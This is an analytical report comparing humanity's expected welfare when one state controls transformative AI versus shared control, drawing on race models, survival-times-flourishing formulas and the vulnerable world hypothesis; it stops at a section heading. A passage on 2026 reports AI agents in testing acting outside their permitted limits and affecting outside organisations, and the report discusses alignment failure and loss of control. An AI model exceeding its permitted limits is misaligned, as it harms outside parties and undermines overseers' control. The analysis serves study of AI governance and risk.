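# Expected welfare of all humanity when one state controls transformative AI and when control is shared

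## What is compared, and how expected welfare is calculated

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and the balance of military power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Governments care who controls it partly because the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a technological and military lead large enough to dominate the whole world. A state with that advantage could decide how everyone else lives, whereas several states that kept pace with each other, or built the technology together, would have to settle this among themselves. The question is which of these arrangements would leave humanity as a whole better off.

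People who worry about reckless competition will want a single state to control transformative AI, while those who worry about tyranny will want several. Both could be right about the danger they have in mind, so the comparison has to add the dangers together. It counts every person's welfare equally, whatever their nationality, without presuming any state to be benevolent or malevolent.

### Sole control and shared control

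Sole control means that one state controls transformative AI and no other actor can stop it from using the AI as it chooses. Much of the literature calls this the "unipolar" case. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post that sketches ways the contest over AI might end, describes a nuclear-armed state that secretly builds superintelligence (AI well beyond the best human minds), gains a large lead, and can then demand whatever it wants from other countries. In a variant, rivals discover the project early but underestimate the danger and accept token concessions, which gives the leader the extra months it needs.

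Shared control means that several states each hold enough control that none can impose its will on the rest. One form is a joint project, a single AI development programme that several states govern together. In the post's example, the nuclear-armed states move all frontier AI development into one datacentre complex, agree on inspections, and build a superintelligence that answers to all of their governments. The other form is a balance of powers, in which several states each have their own transformative AI and can check one another. In the post's example of this, rivals stay nearly equal in strength because each can sabotage any project that might pull ahead, until they sign a treaty that AI systems enforce.

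Building transformative AI first does not guarantee sole control of it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) could become a de facto world government. But it adds that other countries might preserve a balance of power with a single leading government by threatening war, or threatening to withhold parts needed to make chips, unless they get a copy of the model.

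If five allied states run a joint project and dominate everyone else, control is shared among them, since no member can impose its will on the other four. To someone in a sixth country, this may look much like sole control. The case still counts as shared control, but the sum has to include the sixth country's welfare.

The number of states that control transformative AI doesn't determine how many people decide how it is used. A power-holder is a person with a real share in that decision. Two equally powerful dictatorships could have two power-holders in total, while one functioning democracy might have millions.

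### Systems, projects and states

Writers use "unipolar" and "multipolar" to count different things. In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein count AI systems. They call a future unipolar if one superintelligence shapes it, and they tentatively judge that a future with many would be safer. In their example, each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single system would then have a 90 per cent chance of not sharing them, but among many systems about a tenth would, and that may be enough to protect humanity, so long as the systems do not fight each other endlessly.

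This argument is reasonable for systems but doesn't carry over to states. One state could run thousands of differently trained systems, and five states could all run copies of the same model, in which case they would all share any hidden flaw in it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, adds that different parties across society may control different instances of one AI, as usually happens with new technologies.

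The number of development projects is also distinct from the number of controlling states. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson consider whether the United States and its allies should merge their AGI efforts. They find the answer very unclear but lean against merging, because it would concentrate power. Merging three American laboratories into one would remove two projects without changing the number of controlling states. The merger might still matter indirectly, because Hadshar and Davidson think it could prompt China to centralise too. A government can also take over a private project that it considers too powerful, which is one reason Grace's summary separates the size of the group that works on a project from the size of the group that controls it.

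### The singleton and its descendants

The question predates current AI. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), which wrote up informal remarks from 2002, borrowed the term "singleton" from set theory to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that was self-enforcing everywhere.

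"Singleton" is therefore a much broader category than sole control by one state. A joint project that included every major power might well be a singleton, even though those powers would share control of it.

According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that are costly even when they never end in war. He worries that a bad singleton would harm the whole world at once: "All the eggs are in one basket." When an ordinary state goes wrong, some of its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies can serve as a model for reformers. A bad singleton has no neighbours, so these remedies are unavailable, and it might last indefinitely if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every challenge from within.

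Bostrom's list of problems that a good singleton could avert includes a single state gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm or dispossess everybody else. He counts some cases of sole control among the dangers, so his arguments for global coordination do not automatically apply to whichever state gains control of transformative AI first.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) applied the idea to AI and introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". In Grace's summary of the argument, a project gains such an advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of everyone else's, and faster progress widens the gap, so a competitor who starts only slightly later may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied, in a dissent printed with Grace's summary, that new technologies normally spread before any small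 group can exploit them in this way. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. His estimate is for small teams, and a large state would start with far more resources.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts expert opinion into three camps. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralise its opponents easily. Adherents of the extinction doctrine mostly agree that the technology will be that powerful, but expect humanity to lose control of it. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over many human tasks without upsetting the system of sovereign states. Comparing sole with shared control means assuming that much of the dominance doctrine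 is right, because no state would ever have sole control under the replacement doctrine, and under the extinction doctrine neither arrangement is likely to last long enough for its merits to matter much.

### National interest and the welfare of humanity

Much of the public argument is about whether a particular country ought to win, rather than this comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) separates two claims that are often made together: that racing serves a nation's own interest, and that the nation morally ought to race. Someone can accept the first without accepting the second. On a cosmopolitan view of morality, the second requires the nation's victory to be much better for the world.

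Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the self-interested case for racing, which they argue against, as a prisoner's dilemma, and they warn that only the order of the numbers matters. Each of two states gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever its rival does, each state gets more by racing (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), so both race and get 2, though each would have got 3 if neither had raced.

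Even if its payoffs are accurate, the matrix doesn't measure the welfare of humanity, because it includes only payoffs to two states. These are usually the United States and China, and most people live in neither. One state's victory could be very good for its own citizens and disastrous for everyone else, or it could be good for both groups.

### Surviving times flourishing

Expected welfare is the welfare of all people in each possible outcome, weighted by that outcome's probability and added up. There are too many outcomes to list, so the calculation has to be simplified. One convenient method, from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), is to calculate the expected value of the future as the product of two factors. Surviving is the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing is the expected value of the future if that loss is avoided.

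MacAskill supposes an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future that, given survival, is 10 per cent as good as the best one feasible. The product is 8 per cent. Either eliminating the risk of catastrophe or improving the surviving future to 12.5 per cent of the best feasible would raise the product to 10 per cent. A safer arrangement can therefore have lower expected welfare if the future it leads to is sufficiently worse.

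Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) calculates expected value as the chance of survival times the value given survival, plus the chance of catastrophe times the value given catastrophe. If extinction is set at 0, the second term disappears, leaving only the first product. Few disasters are worth exactly 0, so Forethought also counts as a catastrophe anything that makes a future within 0.1 percentage points of 0 almost certain, on a scale where the best feasible future is 1.

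For sole and shared control, three kinds of disaster take the place of "not surviving". In an alignment failure, AI pursues aims its controllers did not intend, with catastrophic results. Misuse is the use of powerful AI for mass harm by people or groups outside the governments that control it. The third disaster is catastrophic war. Let *a*, *m* and *w* be their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier disasters not having happened. The chance of avoiding all three is

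S = (1 − a)(1 − m)(1 − w)

The conditions ensure that no doomed world is counted twice. If each probability is 10 per cent, S is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. Subtracting the three risks from 1 would instead give 0.70.

This report uses "abuse" to mean the use of AI by its controllers to rule for their own benefit at others' expense. The literature often calls this "misuse". For example, when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list catastrophic misuse among the risks of AGI, they mean that whoever gets control might use it to dominate the world for malevolent ends. Abuse lowers the value of a future in which humanity has survived, so including it in S as well would count the same harm against sole control twice.

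The other decision is which outcomes to score at 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. That threshold is sensible for policy, but a war that killed 100 million would leave most of humanity alive, so scoring it at 0 would greatly exaggerate the loss. *w* should therefore cover only wars from which there is no real recovery. The harm from lesser wars should be counted in the value of the future that follows them.

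### The formula

Write S_U for the chance of avoiding catastrophe under sole control and S_S for the chance under shared control. If disaster is avoided under sole control, a great deal depends on what the state then does. Benevolent conduct means that it governs for everyone's benefit, foreigners included, and continues to do so. A government that starts well and turns oppressive twenty years later does not qualify. Let *b* be the probability of benevolent conduct, G the value of the future if the state meets that standard and T the value if it does not. Then

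expected welfare under sole control = S_U × [bG + (1 − b)T]

For shared control, let V be the value of the future when disaster is avoided:

expected welfare under shared control = S_S × V

The expression for shared control has no *b* because V is already an average over good and bad behaviour by the states that share power, and over joint projects and balances of power. G and T are averages too. Real conduct comes in degrees, and the sharp line between benevolent and not benevolent is a simplification that keeps the algebra short.

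The two arrangements are equally good when

S_U × [bG + (1 − b)T] = S_S × V

Divide both sides by S_U, and call S_S/S_U the survival ratio, R. This is the chance of avoiding catastrophe under shared control divided by the chance under sole control. Then

T + b(G − T) = R × V

and, solving for *b*,

b* = (R × V − T) / (G − T)

This is the break-even benevolence, the probability of benevolent conduct at which the two arrangements have equal expected welfare. As long as G is greater than T, sole control has higher expected welfare than shared control when *b* is above b* and lower when *b* is below it. b* depends on the survival chances only through their ratio, so halving both would worsen everyone's prospects but leave b* unchanged. Multiplying G, V and T by the same positive number also leaves b* unchanged, so the units of welfare don't matter. The position of the zero does matter, and T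 can be negative if life under the worst regimes would be worse than no life at all.

An invented case shows how the formula works. None of its numbers is an estimate of anything.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| G | value under sole control if conduct is benevolent | 1 |
| T | value under sole control if it is not | 0.1 |
| V | value under shared control | 0.7 |
| S_U | chance of avoiding catastrophe, sole control | 0.85 |
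| S_S | chance of avoiding catastrophe, shared control | 0.75 |

The survival ratio is 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88, and multiplying it by V gives about 0.62. Subtracting T leaves 0.52, and dividing that by G − T, which is 0.9, gives a b* of about 0.58. Sole control therefore yields higher expected welfare only if the probability that the state will govern for everybody, and continue to do so, is above about 0.58. At a probability of 0.5, sole control yields about 0.47, compared with 0.53 for shared control. At 0.7, sole control yields 0.62, which is more than shared control.

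In this example, sole control raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points. It still requires a fairly trustworthy state, because welfare drops from 0.7 to 0.1 if the state turns out badly.

The estimate of *b* must be the probability of benevolent conduct given that catastrophe has been avoided, and G, T and V are subject to the same condition. This matters because, as Forethought warns, survival and the quality of the future may be correlated. Its example is a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If well run, the world faces a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, has a future worth 19 per cent of the best feasible. If badly run, it faces a 38 per cent risk and has a future worth 1 per cent. Multiplying the overall chance of survival (80 per cent) by the plain average of the two futures (10 per cent) gives an expected value of 8 per cent. The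 correct figure is about 9.6 per cent, because the well-run world is more likely to survive. Similarly, if the governments careful enough to avoid an alignment failure are also more likely to treat foreigners decently, the right *b* is higher than a general opinion of governments would suggest.

### Having control and trying to get it

So far the calculation treats both arrangements as already in place. A government deciding whether to race for dominance faces a different choice, because it might fail, and the attempt might itself cause a disaster. Bostrom made the point early: creating a singleton by force, against opponents with significant power of their own, brings costs and risks that are separate from the merits of the singleton. (He added that trying to prevent one can be costly too.)

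Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that it fails harmlessly and leaves control shared. In the remaining cases the attempt ends in catastrophe, worth 0. Then

expected welfare of trying = p × (welfare under sole control) + q × (welfare under shared control)

In the invented case with *b* at 70 per cent, sole control is worth 0.62 and shared control 0.53. If an attempt to gain sole control has a 50 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of harmless failure, it is worth about 0.47. That is less than the value of shared control, so the attempt would be a mistake even though sole control itself is worth more.

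*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* contains the only published guesses that separate the two questions. It gives an attempt at a unipolar outcome a 1 in 4 chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because of corner-cutting on safety and the potential for misuse, and an attempt at a multipolar outcome a 3 in 4 chance. The survival ratio is therefore 3, compared with 0.88 in the invented case. These are one person's guesses, given without a derivation, and they describe attempts at each outcome, so they can't be used as values for S_U and S_S in a world where the arrangement is already settled. Using them that way would imply that sole control isn't worthwhile even if the state is certain to be benevolent, but that conclusion would be based on the risks of getting there.

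### What a single number leaves out

Suppose a state with sole control governs for everyone's benefit, and people everywhere are healthy, rich and content. None of them can vote the government out, and those who live abroad never agreed to it. This world gets the value G under the formula, the highest in the invented case. Many people would still say that something has gone badly wrong, because everyone has a right to a say in how they are ruled, even if they are treated well.

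MacAskill's argument does not assume that outcomes are all that matters in morality, and he explicitly leaves aside whether a great future would have to come about through a just or legitimate process. V also leaves this out, so a joint project that states entered by treaty could have the same V as one they joined under threat.

The calculation also leaves out fairness. Hadshar and Davidson object to concentrated power because it is unfair and because it probably makes humanity less likely to reflect together on its future. The second effect could in principle lower G or T, but unfairness need not change either. Each person's welfare has equal weight, but the total can be high whether everybody does fairly well or some do extremely well while others have little. Forethought notes in its discussion of world government that most beings with moral status are future ones, and that animals and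 digital minds may have moral status too. The total includes future people but not animals or digital minds.

How much this matters depends on what legitimacy is. If it is one good among others, anyone who values it can lower G for a state that rules without consent and recalculate. But if legitimacy limits what a state may do to people, however well they fare as a result, then no value of *b* would entitle a state to sole control.

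## Alignment failure with one developer, with several, and in a race

A developer with a powerful AI system ready to switch on can test it for another six months or switch it on now. If nobody else is close, the only downside of waiting is the delay. If a rival might finish in three months, waiting could mean losing all the advantages of being first, and the developer may accept a risk it would otherwise refuse. The rival reasons the same way, so both can end up running a risk that each thinks is too high. An alignment failure would also harm people in countries that took no part in the race.

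The probability of alignment failure, *a* in the formula for survival, therefore depends on both the number of developers and whether they are racing. Two states that trust each other might both develop AI slowly, while a state with sole control may have raced recklessly to get it.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this reasoning into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability.

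The number μ determines how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. If μ is large, teams usually differ in capability by more than any of them could gain by skimping on safety. If μ is close to 0, the team that skimps most on safety wins.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

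Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

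s = μ/(en)

or at total safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 per cent. Extra teams make things worse because a team that will probably lose anyway gives up little by gambling.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take large risks and strong ones are more careful. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would have to set its safety level at least Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, the highest at which overtaking is not worthwhile for the runner-up. The smaller its lead, the more risk the leader has to take, and it can choose total safety without being overtaken only if Δ is at least *e*.

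The formulas give these risks of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When μ is 2, two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's take no risks, but they face a 42 per cent chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities. Public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge. If enmity is 0.5 and μ is 1, two teams face a 56 per cent risk when each knows only its own capability and a 42 per cent risk when everything is public. Adding teams can also occasionally reduce the risk. When capabilities are private and matter a great deal, only weak teams take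 risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals.

A single team in this model has no competitors, so it would choose total safety and never cause a disaster. As an argument for sole control, this result depends on the model's assumption that any team can achieve total safety by going slowly enough. A real developer might not know how to align its AI however long it waited. The model therefore includes only the risk that competition adds, and a lone developer would still face any risk that remains without competition.

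Several states could also have the advantage of a single team if they worked together. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge, and five states that merged their programmes would be one team.

### Luck and laggards

In that model, the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, which matters less as a quantity called decisiveness rises. In its race between two states, a state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1, and 88 per cent of the time if it is 10. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so states stay careful, and risk usually rises with decisiveness.

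Luck also affects whether public knowledge makes a race more dangerous. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut corners drastically when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In their main illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness passes about 6.

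Their examples include the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. The case illustrates the model but doesn't test it, though it shows that a government can race because it thinks it is behind when it is well ahead.

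Emery-Xu and his co-authors also consider the case where the loser's precautions matter, for example because both states run dangerous tests along the way. The risk is then higher, because each state's caution slows its own progress while part of the benefit goes to others. This case seems closer to how AI is developed, since the loser's systems still exist after another state wins.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the model of a race. Both states learn as the race goes on, so each can deploy a technology now or wait until it understands the risks better. A laggard waits if it has little chance of winning or is only moderately hostile to the leader. But a capable laggard that badly wants to stop its rival will deploy early despite the risks. The danger falls if this laggard catches up, so a modest lead can be more dangerous than a tie, whereas in the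 earlier model with public capabilities a bigger lead always made the leader more careful. The leader may even deploy early to win before the laggard causes a disaster.

Partial progress on safety can also increase the overall risk. If researchers make the riskiest version of a technology somewhat safer, states that would have held back may decide to use it.

### Racing or pausing

In all these models, a disaster is at worst moderately worse than losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May, drop that limit. They model two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and the outcome depends on four parameters:

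- the capability gap (Δ), which is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard;
- the winner's advantage (W), which runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes all;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C), on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty (σ), which weakens the link between having a lead and winning, much as low decisiveness does.

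Racing speeds up a state's development of transformative AI, but if that state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. The chance is zero if the winner is a state that paused.

The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and his co-authors report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but that broader catastrophes, such as permanent loss of control, look more likely. Among more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters on that scale. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. These forecasts are about advanced AI in general, so they don't isolate the risk that racing adds. They also don't show that a pause would bring the risk to zero.

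The model produces four strategic worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because each would lose too much in a catastrophe. In Preemption, both race because each fears losing the race more than it fears catastrophe. In Trust, both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but neither wants to be the only one to pause, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

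Roussel and his co-authors give formulas for the boundaries between these worlds. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with σ at 0.1, both race if C is below about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9.

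If both states consider human extinction a hundred times worse than losing the contest between them, both pause, even though they are bitter rivals. But this result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If a government believes it can gain the same speed with a risk of only 1.5 per cent, the first threshold rises from 1.6 to about 25. Governments that agree about how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore still race because they disagree about how likely it is.

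Suppose the frontrunner leads by 0.2 and C is 2, with the other values as before. The states are now in Subversion. The frontrunner pauses, but the laggard races and wins 38 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of catastrophe is about 6 per cent. It would be 15 per cent if both raced and zero if both paused. Two equal states with the same C would be in Trust, where they might both race or both pause. The lead therefore makes the world safer only if equal states would have failed to trust each other and raced.

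### Whether a lead buys caution

The case for dominance starts from the premise that researchers may need to study very capable systems before they can learn to align them. Those systems might also do much of the research. A state with a two-year lead could build them, stop at the first sign of danger, and spend the two years on safety. A state with a two-week lead would not have time to do this, and neither would five equally advanced states unless they had an agreement they all trusted.

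The argument gains force if alignment has to succeed many times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, point out that the first AGI might be safe and a more powerful successor might not be. A state with sole control could take each of these later steps at its own pace, whereas states in a balance of powers would feel the pressure to hurry at every one. (Nobody could force a careless state with sole control to slow down, of course.)

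Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that pursuing dominance leaves little room for the caution that the lead is supposed to allow. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a system has become too dangerous to develop further, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping. Doubling the speed of development would also halve the time researchers have to study each generation of systems, and to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it.

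They also doubt that the lead would last. Companies currently cannot protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) from theft by a determined state, so a rival might catch up by stealing them. The rival might also sabotage a datacentre or go to war before the leader finished. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could create a huge lead before such efforts succeeded. But development that fast would also make it harder for the leader to control its own AI.

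Even a secure lead helps only if the leader knows about it and uses it for safety, and the American record is discouraging on both counts. In the missile race, the United States did not know it was ahead. Emery-Xu and his co-authors note that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become apparent that Germany would lose the war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the earlier prisoner's dilemma to reflect their arguments, cutting the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. A state whose rival holds back now gets 3 whether it races or not. But a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never the worse choice and is sometimes the better one. Their conclusion therefore has to rest on a claim that isn't in the table, that a state can make its rival less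 likely to race by holding back itself and by using deterrence and agreements. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

Both sides could be largely right, because they are describing different periods. A state with a long, secure lead has time to be careful, so *a* may be fairly low once sole control is settled. A state still fighting for the lead lacks that time, and the danger it creates is part of the risk of trying to gain control. The argument that dominance allows caution is therefore strongest for a state that is far ahead without having raced, and much weaker for one that would have to speed up to get there.

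### What developers did in 2026

Companies provide some evidence on whether developers slow down when their rivals might not. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

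Competition was part of the reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* adds that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race models predict, and it gives some support to the idea that a lead makes a developer more cautious. By July the company had revised the policy four more times, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still had an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

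A few months after the change, however, both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI slowed down. During testing, AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits and affected outside organisations. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

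Close competition therefore does not rule out restraint. The companies may have paused partly because a delay of a few weeks is unlikely to decide this contest, which would make it a race of low decisiveness in Emery-Xu and his co-authors' sense. The incidents may also have raised the companies' estimates of the risk. But the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and most were partial or short. Companies also made these decisions, and a government that expected the next few weeks to settle who would dominate the world might well behave differently.

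Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no AI company can slow development on its own without regulation. If they mean it, the companies are in something like the Trust world, where each would stop if it could count on the others to stop.

### One system or many

Racing aside, several systems might still be safer than one, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue from their example in which each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. But this requires a large number of systems. With fifty independent systems, the chance that none is aligned is about half a per cent. With five, it is 59 per cent, so having several systems would not help much in a balance of power among five states that each relied on one.

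The argument also holds only if a few aligned systems are enough to protect people from all the rest. A more hopeful case, in which five systems each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, shows how much this matters. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent, and the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. If the only possible cause of failure is a single flaw they all share, they fail together or not at all, and both figures are 10 per cent.

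| Failures needed to cause a catastrophe | Chance if failures are independent | Chance if they have one common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 41% | 10% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 8% | 10% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 10% |
| All 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

A single system would cause a catastrophe 10 per cent of the time. If one bad system can destroy everybody before the others react, perhaps with a weapon nobody can defend against, having five systems makes catastrophe about four times as likely. If four good systems can contain one bad one, five are slightly safer than one. If a single good system can contain four bad ones, five are vastly safer than one.

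These advantages shrink quickly when failures are linked. If half of each system's 10 per cent risk comes from a flaw that all five share, the chance that all five fail is about 5 per cent, five thousand times what it would be if the failures were independent. Such links are likely because developers learn from one another's methods and tend to make the same mistakes. Theft creates an even closer link, because a state that keeps up by stealing its rival's model copies its flaws too.

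If misuse and war are equally likely under both arrangements, the survival ratio R depends only on the chance of avoiding alignment failure. Sole control with one system gives a 90 per cent chance. Shared control with five independent systems gives 59 per cent if one failure is enough for catastrophe, so R is about 0.66. If catastrophe requires all five to fail, the chance is almost 100 per cent and R is about 1.11. If one common cause would make all five fail together, shared control also gives 90 per cent and R is exactly 1.

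The calculations above assume a 10 per cent risk for each system, which is low for states that are racing. If haste doubled the risk to 20 per cent, the chance of at least one failure among five independent systems would be 67 per cent, and R would fall to 0.36 if one failure were enough for catastrophe. If all five had to fail, the chance of catastrophe would still be only 0.03 per cent, so R would barely change. If a single common cause made all five fail together, R would be 0.89, and the race would have cancelled any safety expected from having several systems.

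## Misuse when more or fewer actors hold powerful AI

An AI system that does exactly what its controllers intend is still dangerous if a terrorist group obtains a copy. This risk is called misuse, or *m* in the formula for survival, and it does not include destruction that power-holders themselves want.

Shared control looks more vulnerable to misuse. If five states each have their own system, thieves have at least five sets of weights to target and five groups of staff to bribe. If one of the five is careless, nobody has the authority to make it improve. A state with sole control could lock up its only copy and shut down anyone who tried to build another.

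### The vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) makes the best-known case for strong enforcement. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks humanity has avoided one so far by luck. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to make one, no government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.

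According to the hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

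Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1:** individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- **Type 2a:** powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it, for example because whoever strikes first is safe from retaliation.
- **Type 2b:** a great many people have an incentive to do something slightly harmful, and the combined harm is devastating. His example is a much more severe version of global warming.
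- **Type 0:** a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors set off a disaster by mistake.

Type 1 is the one that matters for *m*. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and can't be deterred, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Reducing their number might not help much, because nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let each user kill a million people or a billion, and so whether ruining civilisation would take thousands of users or only one. He suggests that halving the residual might cut the Type 1 risk by just 5 or 10 per cent.

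He concludes that a general defence against Type 1 needs policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. To show what this could involve, he imagines everyone wearing a camera and microphone around the neck, with AI monitoring the footage and alerting human officers. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. National policing would still leave a gap, because if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody. Something therefore has to be able to make every state comply. Type 2a also requires global governance, because the danger in that case comes from states themselves.

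Waiting until the threat is obvious may not work either, because such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead.

This argument is less favourable to sole control than it first appears. Bostrom says that one sufficiently dominant superpower would in theory be enough, but so would international institutions that could reliably enforce the few rules that matter. A joint project might provide such institutions. Under a balance of powers, the parties would have to negotiate them, and Bostrom's main precedent is discouraging. Everyone accepted that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

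His threshold for devastation is also much lower than *m* requires. He counts any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from many such events, so most of them, like lesser wars, don't belong in *m*.

### The price of surveillance

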